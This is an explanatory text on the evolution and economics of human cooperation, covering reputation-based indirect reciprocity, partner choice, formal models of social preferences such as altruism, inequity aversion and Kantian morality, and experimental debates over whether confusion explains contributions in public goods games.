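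Results for shared reputations may not hold for private ones. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) describe the stability of cooperation under private judgement as an open question, develop a way to analyse it, and examine how well each of the eight norms resists unconditional cooperators and defectors. Gossip can reduce disagreement about reputations by spreading the same information to everyone. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes another possible remedy, which is to replace the labels "good" and "bad" with graded scores.

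People can also make image scoring more forgiving. With b = 3 and no errors, suppose observers overlook a random two thirds of refusals. Refusing then gives Anna a one-in-three chance of losing a benefit of 3, an expected loss of 1, which equals what she saves by not helping. She therefore does equally well whether she helps Ben or turns him away. The same is true when the recipient is good, so players who ignore the rule do as well as those who follow it.

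### Evidence from the laboratory

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) reviews experiments on whether people behave in these ways. In one, Wedekind and Milinski divided 80 Swiss students into groups of ten and gave them pseudonyms. After seeing all of another student's earlier choices, a donor could pay 2 francs to give that student 4. The students knew the people they helped could not repay them. In seven of the eight groups, those who received money had a higher average image score than those who did not.

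This result fits standing as well as image scoring, since generous people get more help under both. To tell the two apart, Milinski and colleagues formed 23 groups of six participants and added to each group one player whom they had secretly told to refuse every request. If people judge each other by standing, refusing to help this player should not damage anyone's reputation. But participants penalised those who refused almost as often as image scoring predicts. Those who had refused the player also helped other people more, apparently to make up for it.

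Milinski argues that standing requires too much information. To judge whether a refusal was justified, an observer must know the standing of the person refused, which may depend on whom that person refused earlier, and so on. But someone with an image score of +15 still looks cooperative to an observer who missed a few choices. However, the participants in this experiment had seen every interaction, so missing information can explain their behaviour only if they were following a habit formed outside the laboratory.

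Other evidence is less favourable to image scoring. *Helping in humans and other animals* cites more recent studies in which people did consider the context of a helpful or punitive act. Glynatsi and colleagues regard human behaviour as largely consistent with the principles of the leading eight, but describe the evidence on justified refusals as mixed.

Reputation can also support contributions to a public good. In another experiment that Milinski reviews, groups of six alternated between a public goods game and a game in which they could help each other individually, keeping the same pseudonyms in both. People who did not contribute received less help in the next round, and contributions stayed high. After round 16, the experimenters told some groups that only public goods rounds would follow, and their contributions collapsed.

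People also reward generosity that does not benefit their own group. In one experiment, participants who gave to UNICEF in front of their group were more likely to receive help from other members. When the group could not see the donations, participants gave far less. In another experiment, students rewarded contributors to a different group's public good as readily as contributors to their own.

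That finding bears on a dispute about whether indirect reciprocity can sustain large-scale cooperation. Schnell and Muthukrishna concluded from a model that it cannot do so by itself. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation*, question the model's assumption that people who help outsiders can be rewarded only by members of their own group. The students' behaviour suggests that this assumption is too strict. But the experimenters had only just formed the groups, and people in long-established groups might be less even-handed towards outsiders.

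### Evidence from the field

Indirect reciprocity requires that people care about how they look to others, and that others reward those who look good. *Helping in humans and other animals* warns that evidence for the first is not evidence for the second, and finds little evidence that people outside the laboratory reward good reputations.

van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, tested for such rewards on a website whose members do each other services free of charge. They created new profiles that differed only in their record of serving others, and used them to send a large number of requests to members around the world. Members were more likely to agree when the profile had a record of helping. Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, looked for both forms of reciprocity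 among 496 people in four rural Colombian communities, where people knew each other outside the games.

Yoeli and colleagues (2013) studied whether people cooperate more when others can see them. They invited residents of housing complexes to join a programme that reduced electricity use when demand was high, which helps prevent blackouts for everyone. Residents signed up on sheets in a shared area. Some sheets asked for names, and others only for a code that neighbours could not connect with anyone. More people signed up when the sheet showed their names. This is good evidence that visibility increases cooperation, but sign-ups do not show whether neighbours later treated the participants any better.

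### Choosing partners

In most of these models and experiments, chance or the experimenter decides who meets whom, and players choose only whether to help. In everyday life, people often choose whom to work with, trade with or marry. If they look for generous partners, being generous now can benefit a person later by attracting partners. Carla chooses Anna because she expects to gain from dealing with her, and she needs no wish to reward Anna for anything.

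Suppose Carla wants a partner for a repeated donation game with δ = 0.9. If she and Anna cooperate throughout, each can expect a total of 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. Anna can give up 1 to help a stranger while Carla watches. If Anna would otherwise have no partner, she gains more than she loses by helping when it raises the chance that Carla picks her by more than 5 percentage points. In general, the increase must exceed c(1 − δ) / (b − c).

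Carla also has to judge whether the gift reliably predicts how Anna will behave later. Suppose Ben intends to defect at once, and Carla would leave him after the first round. He can gain only 3 from the partnership, so he benefits from making the same gift only if it raises his chance of being chosen by more than 33 percentage points. If it raises the chance by between 5 and 33 points, only people who intend to cooperate benefit from making it, so Carla has good reason to trust those who do. Above 33 points, cheats will make the gift too.

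Partner choice avoids the flaw in image scoring. Carla gives up nothing when she passes over Ben for someone better, so she needs no further incentive to avoid him. But if Ben is the only partner available, she may have to accept him or go without one.

When several people want the same partner, each has a reason to be more generous than the others. Milinski calls this competitive altruism. Under the standing rule, a person already in good standing gains nothing from an additional gift to someone in bad standing, but a person competing for partners may gain from any gift that outdoes a rival's.

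Experiments suggest that people look for signs of a good partner and that others try to provide them. Rockenbach and Milinski found that people who wanted others to accept them as partners hid the severe punishments they had given, although acceptance depended most on how cooperative they had been seen to be. In a trust game, one player can send money to another, who receives three times the amount and decides how much to return. Receivers who had decided to return money often gave a kind of smile that takes effort to produce, but only when the stakes were high.

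### Reputation as a means or an end

Anna may want a good reputation because it will bring her help and partners, or simply because she wants people to think well of her. If she wants it only for later material gain, she is self-regarding, however generous she looks. If she wants approval for its own sake, she is not self-regarding in the sense used here, because she values something besides her own material payoff. But she is not other-regarding either, since she may not care whether her gift helps Ben, as long as people admire her for it.

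Some experiments show clearly that people seek reputation for gain. Semmann and colleagues gave each participant two pseudonyms for the public goods game. Only one of these also identified the participant in a later game in which people could help each other. Participants contributed much more under the pseudonym that could bring them help later. Since both pseudonyms concealed who they were, a wish for personal approval does not easily explain the difference.

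People can profit from a reputation for being tough rather than generous. Fehr and Fischbacher had people play ten ultimatum games, each with a new partner, for a sum of 10 units. Responders demanded about 3 units on average when proposers could not see how they had behaved before, and more than 4 when proposers could see their past rejections. Of the 94 responders, 82% raised their demands when their past rejections were visible. The responders seem to have understood that a reputation for toughness would bring better offers.

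It is harder to show that people want approval for its own sake. A direct test would use an observer who can neither help Anna later nor tell anyone else what she did. The "watching eyes" experiments came close by using only pictures of eyes. In one, people put more money into a cafeteria honesty box when it carried a photograph of eyes rather than a picture of a flower. Milinski takes such findings as evidence of an unconscious, hard-wired reaction. But later meta-analyses of many such experiments found little evidence that pictures of eyes generally make people more generous.

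Even if people reliably give more when watched, that would not show that they value reputation for its own sake. People who usually gain by behaving well in front of others may do so out of habit when they have nothing to gain. The designer of an artificial agent can separate valuing reputation for itself from valuing it for its benefits, by including reputation in the reward or letting it matter only through later payoffs. With people, an experimenter would have to make sure participants understand that nobody watching can affect what happens to them, and then see whether they still give more than they do alone.

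## Preferences that include other people's outcomes

Anna may help Ben even when nobody can repay her or find out what she did. If so, her utility must include something besides her own material payoff, and economists have proposed several formulas for it. Each formula implies a choice in the donation game, so we can calculate how strong a motive must be to produce cooperation. We assume below that Anna and Ben play the game once and anonymously.

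### Altruism

In the economist's sense, an altruist values other people's payoffs positively, whatever those people have done and however much they already have. The simplest version gives the other player's payoff a fixed weight w:

U = own payoff + w × other's payoff

By cooperating, Anna lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises Ben's by 3, which changes her utility by 3w − 1. She therefore cooperates when w is above 1/3. For any cost and benefit, the condition is

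w > c/b.

This condition doesn't depend on Ben's choice, so above the threshold cooperation is Anna's dominant choice, just as defection is for a self-regarding player. Ben can easily exploit her, because she cooperates even if he defects, which leaves her with −1 and him with 3. A negative w represents spite, and a spiteful player always defects here.

Psychologists usually express the weight as an angle, which they call a person's social value orientation. With Anna's payoff on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis, the angle is the direction in which she would most like to move the two payoffs, and its tangent is w. People who care only about their own payoff are at 0°, those who want the largest joint total are at 45°, and those who want the largest lead over the other person are at −45°. The threshold w = 1/3 corresponds to about 18°, so Anna can be closer to selfishness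 than to equal concern and still cooperate.

In one common test, a person makes 24 choices between neighbouring points on a circle in this diagram. Each point represents an amount for that person and an amount for a stranger, and the totals for the two people across all the choices give the angle. The stranger makes no choices, so the person's beliefs about what the stranger will do cannot affect the answers.

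But a single angle can hide important differences in motive. Suppose Anna prefers 85 for each of them to 100 for herself and 10 for Ben. She may be an altruist with w above 0.2, or she may dislike having so much more than he does. Fehr and Charness leave single-angle measures out of their review of preferences over payoffs because such measures cannot identify people who dislike both having more than others and having less.

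### Inequity aversion

An altruist would never give up money to make someone else poorer. Yet people who give money to strangers may also reject low offers in the ultimatum game, which leaves both players with nothing. No fixed value of w can explain both choices. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), explained them by assuming that some people dislike unequal payoffs. With two players, the utility function is

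U = own payoff − α × (amount by which one is behind) − β × (amount by which one is ahead).

Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β) and that 0 ≤ β < 1. If Anna is ahead and β = 1/2, she is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to Ben. If β were 1, she would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce her lead, which they consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α. In the ultimatum game, a responder with α = 1 rejects any offer below a third of the money.

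Now suppose Ben cooperates in the donation game. If Anna cooperates too, both get 2 and there is no inequality. If she defects, she gets 3 and he gets −1, so she is 4 ahead and her utility is 3 − 4β. Cooperating is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3 − 4β, which means β ≥ 1/4. In general, she gains c by defecting and opens a gap of b + c, so the condition is

β ≥ c / (b + c).

If Ben defects, Anna gets 0 by defecting and −1 − 4α by cooperating, since she would lose 1 and fall 4 behind him. No value of α or β makes her cooperate with a defector. When both players have a β above 1/4, the dilemma therefore becomes a coordination game, in which each wants to do what the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

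To cooperate, Anna must also be fairly sure that Ben will. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

p ≥ (1 + 4α) / (4α + 4β).

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, she must be 85% confident. If α is at least as large as β, the required confidence is above one half, so cooperation is never risk-dominant in the one-shot game, however much the players dislike inequality.

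If only one of them has a large enough β, mutual defection is the only equilibrium when they choose at the same time. They can still cooperate if one moves first. Suppose Ben is self-regarding, moves first, and knows that Anna dislikes inequality. He cooperates because she will copy his move, so he will get 2 instead of 0. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than people who chose simultaneously.

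People's views of what is equitable also depend on the situation. Fehr and Schmidt use equality as the standard because participants enter the laboratory as equals and get their roles by chance. Suppose instead that two people choose how much to invest, and chance sets their rates of return. Anna invests 20 and earns 4 per unit, while Ben invests 10 and earns 2 per unit, so they have 100 to divide. A strict egalitarian would give Anna 50, someone who wants to reward investment but not luck would give her about 67, and a libertarian would give her the 80 she produced. Cappelen and colleagues, whose work Fehr and Charness review, found all three views among their participants. If Anna keeps 80, she may be acting on a principle of fairness, even though an observer would probably call her selfish.

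Charness and Rabin proposed a preference that can also favour cooperators but never leads anyone to harm another person. It combines a player's own payoff with the total payoff and the payoff of whoever is worst off:

U = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × [m × lowest payoff + (1 − m) × total payoff]

When m = 0, this is altruism with w = λ. When m = 1/2, Anna cooperates with a cooperator if λ is above 0.29, but with a defector only if λ is above 0.67, because cooperating with a defector leaves her worst off.

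### Acting as if everyone did the same

People sometimes decide what to do by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, turned this question into a preference, which they arrived at by working out what natural selection would favour. Write π(x, y) for the payoff of someone who chooses x when the other player chooses y. The utility function is

U = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

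The first part is what the player actually gets, and the second is what the player would get if the other player made the same choice. The weight κ, the "degree of morality", runs from 0 to 1. A player with κ = 0 is purely selfish, while a player with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if everyone did it, regardless of what they expect the other player to do. Alger and Weibull compare this to Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

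In the donation game, cooperating lowers Anna's actual payoff by 1 and raises her payoff in the imagined case from 0 to 2. Her utility changes by −(1 − κ) + 2κ = 3κ − 1, so she cooperates when κ is above 1/3, or in general when κ > c/b. The threshold is the same as for altruism, and again it does not depend on Ben's choice. Anna need not believe that her choice influences his.

The next table compares Anna's utility from each outcome under the three main preferences, with weights high enough for cooperation to be possible.

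| Anna's choice, Ben's choice | Material payoff | Altruism, w = 0.5 | Inequity aversion, α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | Kantian, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 | 0.5 | −3.4 | 0.5 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Intentions, expectations and the act of giving

Anna may also care why Ben acts as he does. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model of reciprocity, as Fehr and Charness present it, utility is

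U = own payoff + γ × (other's kindness to oneself, as one perceives it) × (one's own kindness to the other).

An unkind act counts as negative kindness, so Anna gains utility by answering kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. Rabin measures kindness from the payoffs at stake and what each player believes the other expects. As a rough illustration, cooperating can be scored as +1 and defecting as −1. If Anna expects Ben to cooperate, she gets 2 + γ by cooperating and 3 − γ by defecting, so she cooperates when γ is at least 1/2. If she expects him to defect, she defects too. As with inequity aversion, mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibria.

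This differs from the direct reciprocity of repeated games because Anna expects no later benefit from responding in kind. In a later review, *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) note that researchers often call it "strong reciprocity" for this reason. They also describe a version in which people respond to the other person's character, so Anna is kind to Ben if she thinks he is generous, whatever he intended by a particular act.

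A guilt-averse person dislikes letting others down. If Anna thinks that Ben puts a probability q on her cooperating, she thinks he expects 3q from her on average. By defecting she disappoints him by that amount, and her utility is

U = own payoff − g × 3q,

where g measures how sensitive she is to guilt. She cooperates when 3gq ≥ 1. With g = 1/2, for example, she cooperates if she thinks that Ben considers her at least 67% likely to do so. Guilt aversion can explain why people help, but not why they pay to reduce someone else's payoff.

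Finally, Anna may value giving in itself. The economist James Andreoni called the satisfaction people get from their own giving "warm glow", and argued that many donors have this motive alongside concern for the recipient. If giving is worth v to Anna apart from what it does for Ben, she cooperates when

3w + v > 1.

Someone who cares nothing for Ben's payoff would then need a v above 1.

### Telling the preferences apart

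An altruist with w = 0.5, a Kantian with κ = 0.5 and a warm-glow giver with v = 2 all cooperate in the donation game, whatever they expect the other player to do, so an experimenter has to change the game to find out which of them Anna is.

The experimenter can separate concern for Ben from warm glow by promising to give Ben the 3 if Anna does not. Anna can then save 1 without affecting his payoff, so an altruist stops giving, however large w is. A warm-glow giver continues as long as v is above 1, because she still wants the gift to come from her. Stopping is weaker evidence than continuing, since Anna may have both motives. With w = 1/4 and v = 1/2, for example, she gives in the original game and stops in the new one, although neither motive alone would have made her give.

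An experimenter can separate Kantians from altruists by making Anna's contribution useless unless Ben contributes too. Suppose each can pay 1 towards a project that returns 3 to each of them, but only if both pay. If Anna knows that Ben has not paid, an altruist in her place keeps the money, since paying would help nobody. A Kantian with κ above 1/3 pays anyway, because both would gain 2 if both paid.

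Inequity aversion differs from altruism most clearly when the other person is already ahead or would move ahead. In one of Charness and Rabin's tasks, 69% of participants chose 400 for themselves and 750 for someone else over 400 for each. This choice cost them nothing, so a selfish person might have made it too. But half of the participants chose the unequal outcome even when it reduced their own payoff from 400 to 375. An altruist with a w of only 1/14 would do this, but someone who disliked being behind would not. The participants were undergraduates, and Fehr and Charness report that students are less averse to inequality than the general population.

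People respond to the intentions they see behind an offer as well as to its payoffs. In an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, a proposer offered to keep 8 units and give the responder 2. When the proposer could have offered an equal split, 44% of responders rejected the offer. When the proposer had no alternative, only 18% did. The offer's payoffs were the same in both cases, so a preference that depends on payoffs alone cannot explain the difference. Inequity aversion may still account for the 18%, since those responders turned down 2 units even though the proposer had no choice.

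Guilt aversion is harder to isolate. People who believe that others expect them to share do share more often, but they may believe this only because they had already decided to share. Ederer and Stremnitzer avoided this problem by using chance to change the expectations. In their experiment, one player decided whether to trust another, who could send a message beforehand. A random draw then determined whether the second player was likely or unlikely to get the opportunity to share, and both players learned the result. A favourable draw raised the second player's belief about what the first expected, whatever the message had been, but it increased sharing only among players who had promised to share. Fehr and Charness conclude that higher expectations are not always enough to produce guilt-averse behaviour. The result is also consistent with people feeling obliged to keep their promises, for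 which Vanberg had found evidence in an earlier experiment.

People can have more than one of these preferences at once. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated several of these weights together from people's choices in social dilemmas. A model with two or three types of people described the participants well, and every type combined a Kantian concern with a dislike of being ahead, of being behind, or both.

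### Are all motives self-interested?

The objection that all behaviour is selfish, which Dawes dismissed, would make most of these distinctions pointless if it were sound. Its steps are:

1. People who act voluntarily do what they most prefer, given what they believe.
2. The preference they act on is their own.
3. People who act on their own preference are pursuing their own interest.
4. So every voluntary act is self-interested.

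The mistake is in the third step, which confuses whose preference it is with what it is about. In the notation used earlier, Anna's utility is Uᵢ(πᵢ, πⱼ), where i is Anna and j is Ben. The subscript on U shows that the preference is hers, and the terms in brackets show that it is about both her payoff and Ben's. Every agent who maximises utility maximises their own, including one who would give away everything to help a stranger.

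If "self-interested" means "acting on one's own preference", the conclusion follows but is trivial, as Dawes recognised. If it means "aiming at one's own benefit", the third step assumes what the argument was meant to prove.

The first step is open to a similar objection. If "prefer" covers whatever moves a person to act, the step is true almost by definition. Economists often use the word this way, and can write down a utility function for any consistent pattern of choices. But if the word means "enjoy" or "feel inclined to", the step is a claim about psychology that may well be false. People visit sick relatives and return lost wallets when they would rather do something else.

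A more persuasive version adds that people feel good when they get what they want, and that this feeling is their real aim. The eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler replied that such pleasure often depends on wanting something else first. If Anna is pleased to hear that Ben is better off, this may be because she already wanted him to be. Butler's reply weakens the argument but doesn't prove that anyone is an altruist, since Anna might help people only because she has discovered that it makes her feel good.

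We can imagine a choice that would separate these aims. In the first case, Ben receives 3 and the experimenter convinces Anna that he got nothing. In the second, Ben gets nothing and the experimenter convinces her that he received 3. Either way, she will forget having chosen. She should choose the second case if she wants only the pleasant feeling, and the first if she wants Ben to be better off. A defender of egoism could still say that she chooses the first to avoid a moment of guilt while deciding. That might be true, but it would need evidence, because it doesn't follow simply from her doing what she preferred.

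Warm glow could reflect a selfish or an altruistic aim. The number v measures how much Anna values being the one who gives, but not why. If she gives in order to feel good, her ultimate aim is her own pleasure, even though she loses money. If she feels good because she cares about Ben, the feeling is a by-product of an altruistic aim. Someone who keeps giving after the experimenter has promised to make up any gift she withholds must want something besides Ben's gain, such as to feel good or to do her part.

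Concern for self-image is easier to classify, because it is about what Anna believes about herself. Fehr and Charness adapt a model by Bénabou and Tirole in which people give partly because they may later forget their motives and judge their character by what they did. A person with only this motive might prefer not to know whether a profitable choice hurts Ben, since she can then take the money and still think well of herself, whereas someone who cares about Ben has a reason to find out. Fehr and Charness describe image concerns as having "a more self-regarding flavor" than altruism or reciprocity, but think that people probably have both kinds of motive. They cite a meta-analysis in which concern for others appeared considerably more important than self-image.

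Duty can be a motive that is neither self-interested nor altruistic. Anna would feel guilty if she broke a promise, but she may feel that way only because she already thinks people should keep their promises. Her guilt therefore does not show that she keeps the promise for her own sake.

The Kantian formula doesn't support the egoist, even though it contains only Anna's own payoffs, because one of them is a payoff she would receive only if Ben made the same choice. With κ = 1, she cooperates even when she is certain that Ben will defect, knowing that she will lose 1 and won't receive the 2 that made cooperation the right choice by her standard.

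## What human experiments show about motives

Experimenters can infer what a participant values from a choice only if the participant understands the choice and has no other reason for making it. Economists therefore argue by elimination. If people understand the payoffs, know that they will play only once and that nobody can trace their choices, and still give money to a stranger, economists conclude that self-interest cannot explain the gift and that the givers must value what happens to the stranger. Critics reply that many participants misunderstand the game, that others hope to influence the people they play with, and that even an informed giver with nothing to gain may be following a rule rather than acting out of concern for the stranger.

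### Giving in one-shot games

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives Anna a sum of money and lets her pass any part of it to Ben, who has no say. If she cares only about her own payoff, she keeps everything. Fehr and Charness report that people in her position give away about 20% on average, although they play only once and anonymously. In the ultimatum game, where Ben can reject the division and leave both of them with nothing, he gets roughly 40%.

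Generous offers in the ultimatum game are poor evidence of generosity because proposers, unlike dictators in the dictator game, have reason to fear rejection. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found that responders rejected 44% of offers of 2 units out of 10. At that rate, a proposer can expect 0.56 × 8 = 4.48 units from such an offer, and 5 from an equal split if the responder is sure to accept it. Even a selfish proposer would then split the money equally.

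Giving in the dictator game also requires a stronger motive than cooperating in the donation game, because Ben gains only 1 for each 1 that Anna gives up. If she gives his payoff a fixed weight w, she gives only if w is above 1, whereas in the donation game she cooperates if w is above 1/3. If she dislikes being ahead, she gives when β is above 1/2, and stops at an equal split. An average gift of 20% could therefore mean that 40% of people split the money equally and the rest keep it all. It could also come from people who enjoy giving, or who think it would be wrong to give nothing.

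According to Fehr and Charness, researchers have observed many of these departures from self-interest with stakes of up to $10,000, so low stakes do not seem to explain them.

Yet people who are generous in one game can look selfish in another. When several responders compete to accept a proposer's offer, they accept offers that leave the proposer with most of the money. A responder who dislikes inequality has little reason to refuse, since somebody else will probably accept and the proposer will be just as far ahead. So selfish behaviour does not prove that people have selfish preferences. Fehr and Charness consider these simple games good evidence that social preferences exist, but a poor way to find out exactly what they are.

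### Measuring conditional cooperation

In the public goods game, people's contributions depend on both their preferences and what they expect others to contribute. Someone willing to match the others contributes nothing if she expects nothing from them. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr introduced a method for separating preferences from expectations. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, describe the method and repeat it with 148 participants.

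The method uses the same game as Fehr and Gächter's experiment, with four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token. Each player first chooses an ordinary contribution, then fills in a schedule stating how much they would contribute if the others contributed an average of 0, 1, and so on up to 20. One randomly chosen member of the group contributes according to their schedule, while the other three make their ordinary contributions. Any line of the schedule may therefore cost the player real money, so a self-regarding player who understands the game enters 0 on all 21 lines.

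Conditional cooperators contribute more when others contribute more, while free riders contribute nothing however much others contribute. The next table compares the results of Fallucchi and colleagues with those of the 2001 experiment and two later ones by Fischbacher and his co-authors.

| Experiment | Participants | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
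| Original, 2001 | 44 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Follow-up, 2010 | 140 | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Follow-up, 2012 | 136 | 71% | 15% | 15% |
| Fallucchi and colleagues | 148 | 53% | 22% | 25% |

These labels cover widely varying behaviour. The 551 participants in six earlier studies filled in 397 different schedules. Only about one person in ten matches the others' contributions exactly on every line, and many conditional cooperators contribute about half as much as the others do.

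If the others contribute 10 tokens on average, a player who matches them loses 6 and gives each of them 4. An altruist with a fixed weight w above 1/2 would contribute everything, whatever the others did, but only 2–3% of participants in these four experiments came close to doing so. Inequity aversion fits the results better. A player who contributes less than the others is ahead of them, and each extra token costs the player 0.6 and narrows the lead by 1, so a player with β above 0.6 would match them exactly. A rule of contributing as much as everyone else would produce the same contributions.

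### Confusion about the payoffs

When people play the public goods game repeatedly, their contributions usually start at about half of their tokens and then decline. *The stability of conditional cooperation* describes two explanations. Self-interested people may need time to work out that contributing loses them money. Alternatively, cooperative people may reduce their contributions when others contribute less than they had hoped.

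If many participants are confused, their schedules may not express a preference. Someone may wrongly believe, for instance, that contributing is profitable when the others contribute a lot. In 2016 Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had people play with computers, so that contributing could not benefit anyone else. About half still behaved like conditional cooperators, contributing more when the computers did.

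Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (2021), then looked for signs of learning in 237 published games with 17,940 participants. Players can discover from their own earnings that contributing costs them money, but this is difficult when large and varying contributions from the others hide the effect. Burton-Chellew and West therefore calculated a player's influence, the share of the possible range of payoffs that the player controls. With N players and a return of m per token, where m is below 1,

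influence = (1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)].

In a group of four with a return of 0.4, influence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or about 33%. In a group of 12 with the same return, it is 12%. Across the 237 games, contributions began at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell faster in games where players had more influence, as one would expect if people were learning from their earnings.

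Concern for others might account for part of this pattern, since each token also does more good when the return is higher or the group is larger. But Burton-Chellew and West found the same pattern among players who didn't know other people were involved, and so could not have been acting out of concern for them. These players could put virtual money into a "black box" and see what came back, without knowing the formula. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. In the two treatments where players had an influence of only 11% or 12%, contributions ended just above 50%. Learning alone can evidently produce the familiar decline, though people who have read the instructions may have other reasons to contribute less.

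Burton-Chellew and West also analysed ten games in which each token returned more than its own value to the person who contributed it. Contributing everything was therefore best for both the player and the group, yet people began by contributing only 66% of their tokens. Neither an altruist nor a well-informed egoist would hold anything back, though a spiteful player might.

In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) tested the two explanations of the decline against each other. Their 616 participants in Lausanne played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. After each round, some groups saw only what the others had contributed, some saw only their own earnings, some saw both, and some saw neither. People who understand the game can work out their earnings from the contributions, so telling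 them their earnings as well should make no difference.

Contributions fell considerably more among people who saw only earnings, from 49% to 18%, than among those who saw only contributions, from 47% to 29%. When people saw both, contributions fell 1.5 percentage points per round faster than when they saw contributions alone. People who saw only contributions did not reduce their own significantly faster than those who saw nothing, although disappointment with the others should have affected only people who knew what the others had done.

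Before these rounds, each participant had played once with computers that chose at random, and 82% had contributed something. They gave up 41% of their tokens on average, although nobody else could benefit. Only 25% later answered correctly that a player's most profitable contribution does not depend on what the others contribute. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked about motives, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible, 28% to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12% said they had put the group's earnings first.

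Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, asked 845 people to fill in contribution schedules for both human and computer groupmates. They classed 76% as conditional cooperators with people and 69% with computers. Average contributions were 6.8 with people and 6.0 with computers. Only 7% of participants were conditional cooperators with people and free riders with computers, which is the pattern we would expect from someone who understood the game and contributed only for other people's sake.

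Filling in one schedule may affect how people fill in the next, but the two groups' first schedules were also similar. Of those who began with people, 74% were conditional cooperators, compared with 73% of those who began with computers. The averages for the two groups were 7.1 and 6.0, respectively.

If confusion is the main reason people contribute, a clear explanation should make them contribute less. In an experiment in Munich with 93 undergraduates, some participants read that contributing nothing would always earn them the most, and why. They were about as likely to be conditional cooperators as participants who read the standard instructions, and did not contribute significantly more or less. But the experiment was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than 3.8 tokens from the 9.2 (out of 20) that participants with the standard instructions first contributed on average.

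Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants more training than usual. The participants then contributed significantly more when grouped with humans than with computers, and the mix of player types also differed. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences, rather than confusion, play the crucial role when people play with each other. They suggested that people contribute to computers mainly because they follow social norms.

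Two critical letters followed in the same journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) argue that Wang and colleagues tested understanding with too easy a question. Wang and colleagues had asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others contributed 30 in total, and no more than 4% of participants misunderstood. But in their second experiment, 74% failed the question from the 2016 study, which asks whether the best contribution depends on what the others contribute. Someone who fully understands the game answers "zero" to the first question and "no" to the second. Strømland and colleagues think some participants may believe their own contribution can affect what others do in the same round. They also cite a study of 2,042 people, about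 40% of whom failed a question much like the easier one.

In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) point out that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with less training, so they could not show that training had reduced confusion. They add that the amount of confusion depends on whether the instructions describe the choice as giving to a common fund or taking from it. They also think the substantial contributions to computers are evidence against Wang and colleagues' conclusion.

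The two sides disagree about whether people contribute to computers out of confusion or because of a social norm, but neither motive is concern for another's payoff. Only the extra amount that people contribute when their groupmates are human is good evidence of that concern. Among the 845 participants, this was 0.8 out of 6.8, or about 12%. The true share could be larger, because the same person may contribute to people out of concern and to computers out of habit. Still, total contributions in the public goods game are much weaker evidence of concern for others than they appear. This objection applies less to dictator games, because it is hard to misunderstand that giving away a dollar leaves you with a dollar less.

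### Hopes of influencing others

Many public goods experiments keep the same people together for several rounds, so they are not one-shot encounters even when the players are anonymous. A self-regarding player may contribute early on to encourage conditional cooperators, and stop when few rounds remain.

If the experimenter announces after the last round that the group will play again, contributions jump back up before they decline once more. Many researchers saw this restart effect as a sign of altruism, with cooperative people giving each other a second chance. They reasoned that people who had learned that contributing loses them money should not have forgotten it. But a restart also adds new rounds, in which a contribution may again influence what the others do.

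*The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic* (2022) reports that the jump in contributions after a restart disappears when group members cannot see each other's contributions. Someone who simply hoped that everyone would now do their share could still have contributed more, so people seem to contribute after a restart mainly to influence each other. The jump also occurred when people knew they were playing with computers programmed to replicate human decisions, which suggests that confusion plays a part too. Neither result explains why people give in games with no later rounds.

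Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment shows that strategy cannot account for all contributions. In the groups that received no information, no one's contribution could influence how anyone else played. Yet contributions fell by only about 1 percentage point per round, and people were still contributing in the last round. Self-interested players who understood the game would have had no reason to contribute, but confused players might have.

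Field evidence suggests that the decline also occurs because people tire of cooperating. In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Each group, typically five people, had to repay a loan jointly, and all its members lost access to further credit if it failed. Members could gain by paying less than their share and leaving the others to make up the difference.

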